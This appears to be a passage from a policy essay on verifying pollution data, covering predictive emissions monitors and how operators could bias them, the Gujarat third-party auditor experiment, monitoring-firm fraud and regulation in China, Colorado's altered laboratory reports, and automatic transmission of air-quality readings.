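Once the measuring instrument is removed, the emissions record depends on the process sensors. Performance Specification 16 requires the operator to check every input at least daily. Sandvig, Weel and Pinguet (2022), in *The uncertainty of a unique Predictive Emissions Monitoring System*, describe how one supplier's software does this. The software checks whether each reading is plausible for the turbine's current operation, then uses a physical model of the engine to check the readings against one another. For example, the energy in the fuel has to match the power and heat that come out. If one sensor's reading is inconsistent with the others, the software can disregard it.

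At the Oswald station, EPA required the operator to test this kind of protection by simulating sensor failures. The software replaces the missing reading with a calculated one, and engineers check how much the emissions estimate changes. If any single failure shifts the estimate by more than 10%, the software must raise an alarm whenever one sensor fails. Otherwise the engineers repeat the test with two failures at a time. During an alarm, the operator must report a fixed emission rate well above the turbines' historical levels, so neglecting a sensor costs the operator money, as it does under missing-data substitution.

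The operator must also feed a stored set of inputs into the software every day and confirm that it gives the same answer as before. This would reveal that someone had altered the model, but it can't reveal errors the model already had, because those affect the answer in the same way every day.

Only a new measurement of the chimney gas can do that. Under Performance Specification 16, the operator must arrange a nine-run test each year and an audit of at least three half-hour runs in each of the other three quarters. The audits can use a portable analyser. At minimum, all these runs total less than eight hours a year. An operator that passes everything in the first year can replace the quarterly audits with one at mid-year. Some companies had asked EPA to require no quarterly audits, arguing that predictive monitors were inherently reliable, but EPA replied that it knew of no data to support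 this.

The terms at Oswald were stricter and required the operator to audit each monitor monthly and, where practicable, under different conditions from the previous audit. These are not the latest terms, because EPA partly approved the operator's request to change the quality checks in a March 2015 letter.

If a monitor fails an audit, or if something changes that could significantly affect emissions, the operator has to recertify it within 60 operating days or 180 calendar days, whichever comes first. Such changes include an ageing turbine, a new way of running the plant, or different pollution controls. At Oswald, the operator would have to retrain the model, repeat the sensor-failure tests, and make at least 30 comparison runs at each of three loads. It would also have to collect 24 hours of data from startups and shutdowns, which Si and colleagues' networks could not handle.

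Frequent retraining may improve accuracy. Si and colleagues cite a year-long study of a gas turbine in which retraining every ten days worked best. But after retraining, the model in use is no longer the one that passed the last audit, and each retraining gives the operator another chance to choose the training data.

### Where an operator could gain

There seems to be no published case of an operator cheating with a predictive monitor. The nearest case involves an instrument that measures emissions. According to Brogdon, Dixon and Campbell (2016), EPA charged the owner and operator of the Berkshire Power plant in Massachusetts with tampering with its continuous emission monitor between 2009 and 2011. The lack of cases is only weak evidence of honesty, because few plants use predictive monitors and it would be hard to prove that a model was made inaccurate on purpose. The opportunities for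 cheating described below are inferred from the rules and how the software works.

An operator could choose a favourable training period. Suppose a turbine emits 46 ppm just after an overhaul and 54 ppm two years later, with the same fuel flow, temperatures and other inputs. A model trained just after the overhaul will still estimate 46 ppm, which is about 15% too low. The quarterly audit allows a 20% difference, so the monitor passes. Ageing is a reason to recertify, but someone at the plant has to decide that the turbine has aged enough to require it.

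The operator also decides which hours to discard before training. Si and colleagues had sensible reasons for their choices, but a less scrupulous engineer could discard the hours with the highest emissions by labeling them instrument faults. EPA requires the operator of a statistically trained monitor to make the training data available, but an inspector would also need the discarded hours.

Whoever controls the sensors can lower the estimate more directly. In an illustrative calculation by Sandvig and colleagues, uncertainty in a single fuel-flow reading accounted for more than 68% of the uncertainty in the emissions estimate, so a small change in that meter's calibration could shift the whole record. The change would have to be too small to trigger the sensor alarm, but the alarm may tolerate large errors. EPA's *Example Specifications and Test Procedures for Predictive Emission Monitoring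 Systems*, the guidance that preceded the present specification, allowed a sensor to drift until the estimate was wrong by almost 20% of the legal limit before the software had to treat the sensor as failed.

As with the probes at the sewage works, the operator has some reason to keep the meter accurate if the same reading helps to control the turbine. But the operator could leave that reading alone and change just the copy of the signal that goes to the monitor.

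Scheduling the test helps the operator less than one might expect. Volkswagen's cars could pass by running cleanly during the test, but here the inspector compares the model's estimate with a measurement. To pass, the operator has to schedule the test for conditions in which the model is accurate, such as the loads and weather most common in the training data.

The operator can also choose among the results. At each load, it may make more than nine runs and discard up to three, as long as nine remain and it reports every run, including the discarded ones. If it makes 12 runs with the same average error and scatter as in the earlier example, keeping them all gives a relative accuracy of about 9%. Discarding the three worst underestimates would typically reduce this to about 7% and lower the correction for bias from about 6% to 4%. An inspector who read the full report could notice that the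 discarded runs were all underestimates.

Finally, the plant may run in conditions that the tests did not cover. Most of the Oswald turbines inject steam to reduce nitrogen oxides. Their envelope allowed both fuel flow and steam flow to range from zero to the maximum. Full fuel with no steam would be inside both ranges, but the training data probably did not include that combination, and emissions would likely be high. EPA therefore required the software at Oswald to compare each minute's critical inputs with the training data and reject unfamiliar combinations. Performance Specification 16 requires only a range for each input, and even at Oswald the operator's own software makes the comparison.

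### A controller that searches for underestimates

A predictive monitor shows how estimated emissions depend on the plant's settings, so an operator can also use it to look for cleaner settings. EPA mentions this as an advantage, as do Si and colleagues. But if the same model guides the plant and produces the compliance record, its errors will no longer be random.

Suppose a controller uses a model to compare 100 combinations of settings that all produce 50 ppm. The model's errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 ppm. The controller picks the combination with the lowest prediction, which will be about 37.5 ppm on average. Because every combination produces the same emissions, the controller has picked the one the model underestimates most, and the chimney still emits 50 ppm.

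| Combinations compared | Lowest prediction, on average | True emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 ppm | 50 ppm |
| 10 | 42.3 ppm | 50 ppm |
| 100 | 37.5 ppm | 50 ppm |
| 1,000 | 33.8 ppm | 50 ppm |

A more thorough search makes the record look better without making the air any cleaner. In the sewage works example, the problem started with an ammonium estimate that was too low, which led the controller to reduce aeration. Here the problem can occur even when the model is right on average and every sensor is accurate.

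Real settings do differ in their emissions, so part of the predicted improvement will usually be genuine. If true emissions and model errors both vary normally and independently across the settings, the genuine share is

variance of true emissions ÷ (variance of true emissions + variance of errors).

With a standard deviation of 5 ppm for both, half of the predicted reduction is real, but if the errors have a standard deviation of only 1 ppm, 96% is real. An accurate model is therefore a good guide where it has plenty of data. But its errors are likely to be largest at settings the plant has rarely used, and a controller searching for settings that improve on past practice will tend to choose those.

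A model trained on old records can treat a setting that coincided with low emissions as one that reduces them. Suppose the staff used to open a bypass vane only at low load, when emissions were already low. The model may learn to associate an open vane with low emissions. A controller that opened the vane at full load would then lower the estimate even if actual emissions did not fall.

In *A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control*, Fayaz, Montiel-Bohorquez and colleagues (2026) used a machine learning model and two years of minute-by-minute data to search for cleaner settings for a cement kiln. When the model included the previous 20 minutes of operation, its nitrogen oxide estimates were off by only 2% on average. It predicted that the optimised settings would reduce nitrogen oxides by 34–64%, but these reductions were not measured in a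 kiln running at those settings. They checked the predictions against the most similar conditions in the plant's records, which should remove some of the least realistic ones. However, two periods with similar recorded settings can still differ in something unrecorded, such as the flame temperature, which is too high to measure reliably.

Certification may not catch a controller's underestimates, because the tests can take place before the controller starts its search. A later audit might catch them if the controller is running the plant at the settings it usually chooses. In the example with 100 combinations, the estimate is 25% too low, so the monitor would fail the 20% limit. With ten combinations, the estimate is about 15% too low, so the monitor would pass. If staff take over from the controller for the audit and return to familiar settings, the monitor would probably pass in both cases.

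An operator that wants accurate estimates can restrict the controller to combinations of settings that appear in the training data. It can also add a larger margin to less certain predictions, so that an uncertain 40 ppm counts as higher than a reliable 45. Potts and colleagues' trust scores could supply this margin, although the controller might still find settings where it is too small. The more dependable method is to measure the chimney gas at the settings the controller chooses, add the measurements to the training data, and repeat until predictions and measurements agree, but this requires the instrument that the operator bought the software to replace.

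## Outside auditors: who chooses, pays and checks them

The operator usually arranges the measurements used to check a predictive monitor, and in many countries it also hires the firm that audits the rest of its pollution record.

Suppose an audit firm checks 15 factories a year and makes a profit of 10,000 rupees on each. Six of the factories exceed their limits and would move to a more lenient auditor if the firm reported it, so honest reports would cost the firm 60,000 rupees a year. If the regulator catches the firm lying, the firm loses its licence and its full annual profit of 150,000 rupees. By the reporting inequality, lying is more profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is at least 40%. The firm has this incentive even if no factory offers a bribe, as long as it knows which reports would lose it clients.

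A client that only wants a pass also has no reason to pay for real measurements. An auditor that skips them can charge less, and an honest competitor can't match the price. A market price below the cost of sampling is therefore a warning sign that a regulator can notice without measuring any pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for a year's audit, or $480 at the time. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) puts the cost of travel and sampling alone at about 26,000 rupees, and the cost of a full audit at a textile plant at about 40,000. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. When the average price doesn't cover sampling, many auditors are probably skipping it, but a low price doesn't prove fraud at any one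 firm, which might accept a loss on audits to sell other services.

### Strict rules on paper

Gujarat's audit system already had most of the safeguards a regulator might think of. The state's High Court introduced it in 1996 because ordinary inspections were failing. Auditors had to visit each plant in three seasons, measure its air and water pollution, and send a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which oversees about 20,000 plants. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, had to get a new certificate every two years, and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. No audit firm could keep the same client for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate, and a plant that filed no report could have its water and electricity cut off.

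Even so, regulators, auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. The board thought them useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, complaining that the board never followed up on them.

### What the experiment changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on a two-year experiment in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. It covered all 473 plants they identified as subject to these audits, most of which were textile factories. They chose 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 to hire and pay auditors as before.

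Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors knew that 20% of readings would be checked, but the colleges arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the audit.

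In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they calculated

difference = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) ÷ standard deviation of the backcheck readings.

They averaged the differences for six measures of water pollution, did the same for three air pollutants, and took the mean of the two averages as the auditor's score. A score of zero is a perfect match, and a negative score means the auditor reported too little pollution.

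For example, one of the water measures was biochemical oxygen demand, the oxygen that bacteria use to break down organic waste. At plants whose wastewater got no further treatment elsewhere, the backchecks averaged 191 milligrams per litre, with a standard deviation of 203, against a limit of 30. An auditor that reported 29 at an average plant would get a difference of −0.8 standard deviations. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

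Because the differences used in the score can be positive or negative, an auditor could offset an understated pollutant by overstating another. Pollution also changes over ten days, so even an honest auditor will rarely match a backcheck exactly. Averaging over nine measures and several plants reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

### What the auditors reported

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also carried out backchecks at a sample of the plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors did not know that this might happen. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate matter limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the backchecks found that 59% did. The auditors also reported that 73% of plants had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the backchecks.

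The backchecks did not show the same cluster of readings just below the limit. They would have if plants had been cleaning their gas just enough to comply. The backchecks also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Apparently, it was cheaper for auditors to write down a number just under the limit than to take a sample, even when the sample would have helped the client.

The table combines all the pollutants.

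| Who hired the auditor | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to backchecks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| The researchers | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced this by about 80%, or 23 percentage points, though correcting for differences between the plants that submitted audits and those that did not lowers the estimate to 19 points. Some false reporting continued. For particulate matter, auditors under the new system still reported 39% of plants as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

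The auditors may not have been responsible for all of the 29%. They arranged their visits in advance and the colleges did not, so a plant could have run its filters for the auditor and switched them off afterwards. But plants in both groups could have done this, so it can't account for most of the improvement.

### The same firms under two systems

Better auditors might have volunteered for the new system, which would make the reform look more effective than it was. Duflo and colleagues could test this because some audit firms worked under both the old and new systems at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants the researchers assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. Across all firms, the difference was 15 points.

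This also rules out having more money as the reason the auditors became more honest, since a richer firm could have spent more on sampling for all its clients. The evidence is weaker for the most direct measure, the gap between each audit and its backcheck. The difference within firms points the same way but could be due to chance.

How much each part of the reform contributed is less clear. The researchers introduced random assignment, central pay and backchecks together because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. They also expected the parts to depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with backchecks. An auditor assigned at random but paid 24,000 rupees still can't afford the samples. Higher pay alone isn't enough either. Sampling and travel added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while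 the new fee added only 21,000 to its income, so an auditor that expected no check would have earned more by inventing the readings.

The bonuses for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which gives some idea of their separate effect. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, while reports from the other plants stayed level. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but the set of audit firms in the new system also changed between the two years, and the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random.

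### Cleaner water, but few more plants within the limit

About six months after the last audit, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The reduction was 0.30 for water, while the change for air was small and could have been due to chance. Without the most extreme readings, the overall effect falls to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

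The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A reduction of 0.21 standard deviations in biochemical oxygen demand is about 43 milligrams per litre, which would bring an average plant from 191 down to 148, still almost five times the limit. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They faced the greatest risk from a true report, because the board kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

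The board did impose those penalties, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants at least once. More truthful audits might do little to improve the water where the regulator seldom acts on them.

### India's national rules

Mongabay India reports that Gujarat's government eventually changed its scheme in response to the study to reduce conflicts of interest, but does not describe the changes. The national government partly addressed such conflicts in the Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) published on 29 August 2025. The rules create a profession of registered auditors who can take samples, report violations and calculate compensation for environmental damage. Rule 13 requires that auditors be assigned to projects at random.

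The rest of the Gujarat package is missing or undecided. Rule 14 leaves the size of the audit fee and how it is paid to later guidelines, so plants may still pay their auditors directly. The conflict-of-interest rules bar a plant owner's relatives, employees and business partners from auditing the plant, but they don't provide for a central fund to pay auditors. A new agency will monitor auditors' performance, but the rules don't require a set share of their readings to be backchecked.

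Random assignment may not cover every audit either. The rules list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company behind the project, among the auditors' tasks. Rule 13 makes no exception for these audits, but it is hard to see how a company could assign an audit if its auditor is picked at random. If the guidelines let companies choose their auditors for some purposes, auditors will again have clients to please, and they could carry the habit of pleasing them into the audits that the government assigns.

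The rules have been in force since the day they were published, but no one can audit under them until the government appoints the agency and the agency examines and registers auditors. The government also has to issue guidelines on registration, conduct and fees. There seems to be no published account of an audit under the new rules, so their effect on honesty is still unknown.

Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, by two law students, criticises a different provision, under which a government official's report prevails if it conflicts with an auditor's. The article argues that this makes the audits advisory and discourages companies from investing in them. This criticism has some merit, especially where the official has only looked at documents. But an official who repeats the measurement is doing a backcheck, which would be pointless if it couldn't overrule the auditor.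 The article's other complaint is stronger. The rules require a public register of auditors but not publication of their reports, so people who live beside a plant can't compare a clean report with what they see in the river.

Staffing may matter more than any of these provisions. According to Mongabay India, 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution control boards were vacant in 2025. The government wants the auditors to make up for the missing staff, but somebody still has to check the auditors and act on what they find. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former chairman of Bihar's board, told Mongabay India that information about violations achieves little unless the authorities can enforce the law.

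### China's monitoring firms

China has relied more on punishment. Factories there can hire private firms to do the monitoring the law requires. In October 2022 the environment ministry, the police, the courts and other authorities began a joint campaign against firms that falsified results. By December 2024 they had caught 1,968 firms and sent 167 cases for criminal prosecution, according to ministry figures in Wang (2026), *表演式采样、伪造数据?*, a report for the Southern Metropolis Daily. The head of the ministry's enforcement bureau described four common methods: never going to the site, going but taking no sample, taking a sample but not testing it, and testing it but changing the result.

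These firms were still active in 2026. Reporters from the state broadcaster CCTV followed a team from a firm in Shanxi province that was supposed to sample groundwater in seven villages. The team acted out the procedure for the record but took no groundwater from any of the seven wells, and filled its bottles with drinking water from a villager's house instead. The firm's report gave every well a pass. At another firm, in Jiangxi, a technician faked a noise measurement for a building site by playing white noise in an office.

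环球网's *环境监测单位出222份假报告"包合格"?* describes a case from China's Supreme People's Court in which an environmental monitoring firm won customers by guaranteeing a pass. The firm issued 222 false reports and made more than 760,000 yuan, or about 3,400 yuan (roughly $500) per report. The court convicted the firm and the people responsible.

National figures don't show what share of firms cheat, because they count only those that authorities caught. Figures from Jiading, a district of Shanghai, give some idea. Pan and Zhu (2026), *谁在给环境监测数据"美颜"?*, reported in the Procuratorate Daily that prosecutors there searched more than 700 penalty decisions and found that over a quarter of the district's hundred or so environmental service firms had been penalised for falsifying data or similar offences. The prosecutors began looking after a 2024 case in which a factory hired one firm to treat its wastewater and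 another to maintain its monitor. Both firms falsified data, partly by stopping the sampling at night, and large amounts of waste high in ammonia flowed towards the Yangtze.

The prosecutors' explanation is close to the one from Gujarat. Firms were undercutting one another's prices, some had hired untrained temporary staff, and factories treated the contract as a way to hand over their responsibility. Jiading is now testing a model contract with terms on qualifications, truthful data and damages, hoping that factories will stop choosing firms on price alone. This may help factories that want accurate data but can't judge which firms are reliable, but it won't help with factories that just want a passing result.

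### What the Monitoring Regulation forbids

China's first national regulation devoted to environmental monitoring took effect on 1 January 2026. The State Council's *生态环境监测条例* (2025) lists six kinds of fraud:

1. issuing a report without doing any monitoring;
2. altering or inventing original records or data;
3. deliberately leaving out tests or changing the monitoring conditions;
4. swapping samples, changing the place or time of sampling without permission, or interfering with it;
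5. distorting data by misusing or damaging instruments, changing their settings, using cheating devices, or falsely labelling the state of the monitor or the plant;
6. any other falsification of monitoring data.

The fifth item fits the Xinyu brickworks, which labelled its working kiln as banked. That label is fraud under this regulation, whatever a criminal court decides.

The regulation applies to both the factory and the firm it hires. A factory may not falsify data, tell anyone else to do so, or hint that it wants this done. The main penalties are below.

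| Who falsified the data | Fine in yuan | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | 100,000 to 1 million | An order to stop production, in serious cases |
| Managers and staff responsible at the factory | 50,000 to 200,000 | None listed |
| Monitoring firm | 100,000 to 500,000, or up to 2 million in serious cases | A ban on monitoring work, in serious cases |
| Managers and staff responsible at the firm | 10,000 to 50,000 | A ban of 5 years, 10 in serious cases, or life for a crime |

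The bans on individuals still apply if the owner of a small monitoring firm shuts it after a fine and opens another under a new name. A penalty on the firm alone may have little effect on such an owner. A ban is less of a threat to a temporary worker who would have left anyway, so it matters whether the authorities ban managers or only the workers who handle the samples. In the Jiading case, the two people convicted were on-site maintenance workers.

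If a false report earns 3,400 yuan and discovery brings the minimum fine of 100,000 yuan, a chance of discovery of just over 3% makes a single false report unprofitable. But a firm doesn't pay a separate fine for every report. The firm that guaranteed a pass made more from its 222 reports than the current ordinary maximum fine of 500,000 yuan. Deterring a business on that scale requires the higher band of fines, the ban or prison.

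Even a 3% chance of discovery requires someone to repeat the measurements soon enough for the two sets of results to be comparable. For example, nobody can repeat a noise measurement at a building site after the builders have left.

The regulation does not change who chooses the firm. It requires firms to work independently and to refuse commissions that may conflict with one another, but being paid by the factory it monitors does not count as such a conflict for a firm. It also requires the client to supervise the firm's monitoring more closely. This makes sense if the firm is lazy and the client wants the truth, but in the Gujarat data the client was the reason for the false report.

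### The campaign of September 2026

In September 2026 China's environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said that fraud by monitoring firms was still a serious problem, according to Global Times' *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026). The ministry announced another campaign, in which firms must first inspect themselves and list their own problems. Authorities will then deal with the violations and spot-check for firms that left problems off the list or only pretended to correct them. After that, the ministry plans tighter routine supervision of which firms enter the industry and which have to leave.

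In the first stage, firms are asked to confess, but a firm that has faked hundreds of reports would risk closure by listing them. It will probably list some missing paperwork instead, unless it thinks the spot checks will find the faked reports. American companies that disclosed violations to the EPA also reported mostly minor ones.

A notice issued by five authorities the same month, summarized by Xinhua (2026), may do more to raise the chance that fraud will be discovered. It calls for rewards for insiders and members of the public who report fraud, repeat inspections of firms already penalized, and action against both the companies that commission false reports and those that produce them. Insiders are especially useful because a technician knows whether anyone took a sample from the well.

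It is unclear whether punishment has failed, because there are no regular backchecks to show whether the share of false reports has risen or fallen. The minister still sees a serious problem, but a regulator that searches harder finds more fraud. Even so, a few bad firms are unlikely to have been responsible for almost two thousand cases in a little over two years. Factories kept buying these reports, and new firms could replace those that the authorities closed.

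### Colorado's altered laboratory reports

Colorado had a similar problem with consultants, although the laboratories there seem to have measured correctly. Before an oil company can close an old well site, it has to show the state's Energy and Carbon Management Commission that the soil and groundwater are clean enough. The companies hired consultants to take samples, send them to a laboratory and forward the results. Between 2021 and 2024, staff at two consultancies, Eagle Environmental Consulting and Tasman Geosciences, altered the laboratories' reports before passing them on.

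*Data Integrity Update* (Koepsell, Leonard and Lindley, 2025) presented the commission's finding that the false data affected 404 clean-up projects, 217 of which the commission had already closed as needing no further work. The worst example in *Colorado Cut $11.4 Million in Penalties for Oil Firms Submitting Fake Cleanup* (Hofmann, 2026) involved benzene, which causes cancer. A consultant reduced the benzene figure for a water sample by 99%, to just below the limit of 5 micrograms per litre, so the laboratory had probably found nearly 500. The commission said that some figures were changed by up to a factor of a thousand (quoted in Colorado Politics, 2025).

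Beyond the pollutants, Koepsell and colleagues found changes to dates, staff signatures, sample labels and the quality-control figures that a reviewer would use to judge whether a laboratory test had worked. The commission's staff handled 16,000 forms of this kind in 2024. Someone reading an altered one would have seen a plausible laboratory report and result.

Eagle's lawyer told the state attorney general's office about the fraud in July 2024; no inspector had discovered it. The commission then obtained the original laboratory reports for Chevron's projects and compared 520 of them with the versions it had received. Chevron's own investigation had listed 1,681 false data points, but the commission found about 1,100 altered entries that Chevron had not reported. Chevron may simply have missed them, but the comparison shows why a regulator shouldn't leave the search for fraud to the operator,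 even after a confession.

The commission lacked the power to investigate why the consultants submitted false data, and it referred the matter to criminal prosecutors. Nothing published so far shows that an oil company asked for false data. The companies did benefit, since they could stop cleaning up sites that were still polluted, and they would presumably have favored consultants whose sites closed quickly. According to The Colorado Sun (2025), the commission sent violation notices to subsidiaries of the state's three largest oil and gas producers. Its rules hold operators responsible for what their contractors submit.

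### Most of the penalty suspended

On 24 June 2026 the commission voted 4–1 to settle with six of these subsidiaries. Hofmann puts the original penalties at $13.4 million and says the companies will pay less than $2 million, about half of it towards public projects. The Colorado Sun (2026) puts the original penalties at $11 million. Hofmann reports a 20% discount for settling, while The Colorado Sun reports about 30%. The commission suspended most of what remained after the discount, and can reimpose it if the companies fail to carry out the data checks they agreed to.

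The largest case was Noble Energy, a Chevron subsidiary. Its penalties fell from about $8 million to $400,000, plus $783,003 for projects that included a geothermal energy conference and an outside review of forms that Eagle and Tasman had submitted. The six companies' payments average roughly $5,000 for each of about 400 clean-up projects. The companies also have to take new samples and finish the clean-ups, which removes much of what they gained from the false data but costs them little more than honest reporting would have.

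According to Hofmann, the commission's officials gave three reasons for suspending so much. They wanted to encourage operators to disclose future violations, the companies had agreed to checks that the rules did not strictly require, and the contractors were to blame for the falsification.

Leniency for disclosure can work, but it should go to companies that tell the regulator something new. According to the commission's timeline, Occidental, which had hired Tasman, came forward in August 2024, the same month Tasman says it found the altered data. Chevron notified the commission directly in October, three months after Eagle's lawyer had gone to the state. Civitas followed in December, after the affair had become public. Leniency is therefore easiest to justify for Occidental and hardest for Civitas.

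Reducing a penalty because a contractor was at fault is more dangerous. If an operator pays little whenever someone else changed the numbers, it has less reason to look closely at results that suit it. Commissioner Brett Ackerman, who voted against the settlements, wanted the full penalties because the fraud had been deliberate. Another commissioner, John Messner, thought the settlements were more reasonable than full penalties in a situation that had not come up before. Chevron says it has since added staff and increased its audits of reports. The threat of reimposed penalties should help keep those audits going, at least while it lasts.

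Since April 2025 the commission has also required laboratory reports to have a digital certificate and password protection, and its staff look for signs of editing in the files. This makes it harder for a consultant to change a number after the laboratory has reported it, but the consultant can still take the sample from a cleaner patch of soil.

### What licences and penalties can do while the client chooses

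A licence shows that an auditor knows how to take a sample, and the regulator can revoke it, but it doesn't make the auditor want to report the result accurately. Gujarat's auditors had degrees, certificates and limits on how long they could keep a client, yet the same licensed firms reported more pollution when someone other than the company being audited hired them.

Penalties can deter an auditor from false reporting only if it expects to be caught, and discovery in these cases often depended on luck. It came through undercover reporters in Shanxi and a consultant's own lawyer in Colorado. A firm can't easily estimate the chance of such an event and may well treat it as zero. Penalties on contractors also don't reduce clients' demand for false reports. China's regulation punishes clients who hint at what they want, but a client can encourage false reports without hinting, by hiring the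 cheapest firm and replacing any firm that reports a breach.

Each operator could pay a fixed fee into a common fund, and the regulator would assign the auditors and pay them from it. At Gujarat's rates, a plant would have paid about 21,000 rupees ($420) more a year than for an ordinary audit, plus its share of the cost of backchecks. A plant could still bribe its assigned auditor, and someone would have to oversee whoever ran the fund. When a company chooses and pays the evaluators of its own AI systems, they depend on it in the same way that auditors depend on the plants that hire them.

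Where operators keep the right to choose their auditors, backchecks are probably the best addition to licences and penalties. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence for this among the plants that hired their own auditors. After the colleges had checked one of an audit firm's clients, the firm's later reports on other such plants became more accurate, although those plants still chose and paid it. Its auditors had presumably realised that somebody might now repeat their measurements. The evidence is tentative because the researchers had not set out to test this, and the effect might fade without further checks.

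## Automatic transmission, independent measurement and AI screening of reported data

A backcheck catches a false reading only after somebody has recorded it. To prevent people from altering readings, a regulator can connect the instrument directly to its own server. China did this with its city air monitors between 2012 and 2014, and the official pollution figures jumped as soon as local officials stopped handling them.

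### Chinese cities before and after automation

Local environment bureaus used to collect air quality readings and submit them to the central government without outside validation. Officials' promotions depended partly on meeting targets, so they had a reason to make the air look clean. They could leave out the dirtiest hours or submit a lower number. Under the new system, the stations send their readings to the central government in real time, the public can see them every hour, and the software raises an alert if readings from neighbouring stations conflict.

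Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, compared the figures from 654 stations just before and after the switch to automatic transmission. Connecting a monitor to a server doesn't make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump on that day points to a change in reporting. Reported levels of PM10, which are particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35% and stayed higher. In an earlier version of the study, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) estimated the jump at about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with an average of 99.5 after automation. If the figures reported after automation are right, those reported before it left out about a third of the pollution.

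The earlier version also tests other explanations for the jump. The cities kept the same PM10 instruments, and neither satellite data nor the monitors at five US consulates showed a jump. The new system required at least 20 hours of data a day instead of 12, but this didn't explain the rise either. Some cities switched before their deadline and could have picked a season when the air was getting cleaner, which would have hidden part of the jump. In the 84 cities that waited for the deadline, the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms. Both deadlines fell on 1 January, when Chinese air is near its dirtiest, so the larger jump doesn't necessarily mean that those cities had hidden a larger share.

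Only some cities had been under-reporting. Of the 74 cities with enough data to assess individually, 33 had a statistically clear jump, and in 12 the jump was more than 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to have larger jumps. The pattern across pollutants also fits the officials' incentives. The central government judged cities by an index that depended on PM10 more than 90% of the time. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change.

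Independent measurement had helped to bring about the reform. In 2008 the US Embassy in Beijing began tweeting hourly readings of fine particles from its own monitor, which local officials did not control. The monitor measured the air in only one part of the city, but its readings were typically higher than the official figures, and people began to doubt the government's data.

### What the operator still controls

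Automation worked in these cities because officials had been changing or leaving out readings after the instruments produced them. It does much less to prevent tampering before transmission. The monitor at the Xinyu food factory automatically sent the regulator readings of tap water, and the wrong constant at the Zibo plant altered the figures before they left the data logger.

City monitors can also be physically tampered with. Greenstone and colleagues mention media stories of people spraying water in front of one. But a city usually has several stations measuring similar air, so unusually low pollution readings at one station stand out. A factory chimney normally has only one monitor, on the operator's land, and there are no other readings of the same gas to compare it with.

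India has done much to protect monitoring data in transit. Envirotech Online describes a system in which monitors send readings to the national and state regulators in parallel, and the readings do not pass through a computer at the plant. Plants can see their data only on the regulator's server. However, Observer Research Foundation's *Tackling Industrial Pollution in India* quotes the national regulator's rule that it does not certify or assess the instruments. Plants choose their own instruments and supply the calibration procedure. Few Indian laboratories can check these monitors in the field, and according to Envirotech Online's *Does India need to choose either EU or US EPA standards?*, regulators do not trust the data.

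Calibration matters especially for particles, because most monitors don't weigh them. Sudarshan (2023), in *Monitoring Industrial Pollution in India*, explains that one common type measures the electric charge that passing particles induce in a probe. Engineers typically take nine samples by hand at different boiler loads, weigh the particles, and fit a line to the results:

particle concentration = a + b × signal.

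If the laboratory understates all nine samples by 20%, both a and b will be 20% too low. Every later reading will also be 20% too low until somebody repeats the calibration honestly, even if the regulator receives all the readings unedited.

### A market that depended on monitors

In Surat, a city of 7 million in Gujarat, the state's pollution control board required several hundred plants, most of them textile factories burning coal or lignite, to install monitors. It phased in the requirement in random order, which made it possible to test whether monitors alone reduce pollution. According to an online appendix by Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2024), inspectors' manual samples showed no clear difference between plants that already had monitors and plants still waiting for them. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a reduction of about a fifth. But there is good reason to expect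 little effect, because the board could legally penalise a plant only on the basis of samples taken in person, so a monitor reading that showed a breach added little to the operator's risk of a penalty.

In 2019 the board gave the readings financial consequences through a market in permits to emit particles. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues helped to design the market and tested it in an experiment, described in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (2025). They randomly assigned 162 plants to the market and left 156 under the old rules. All the plants had to have monitors.

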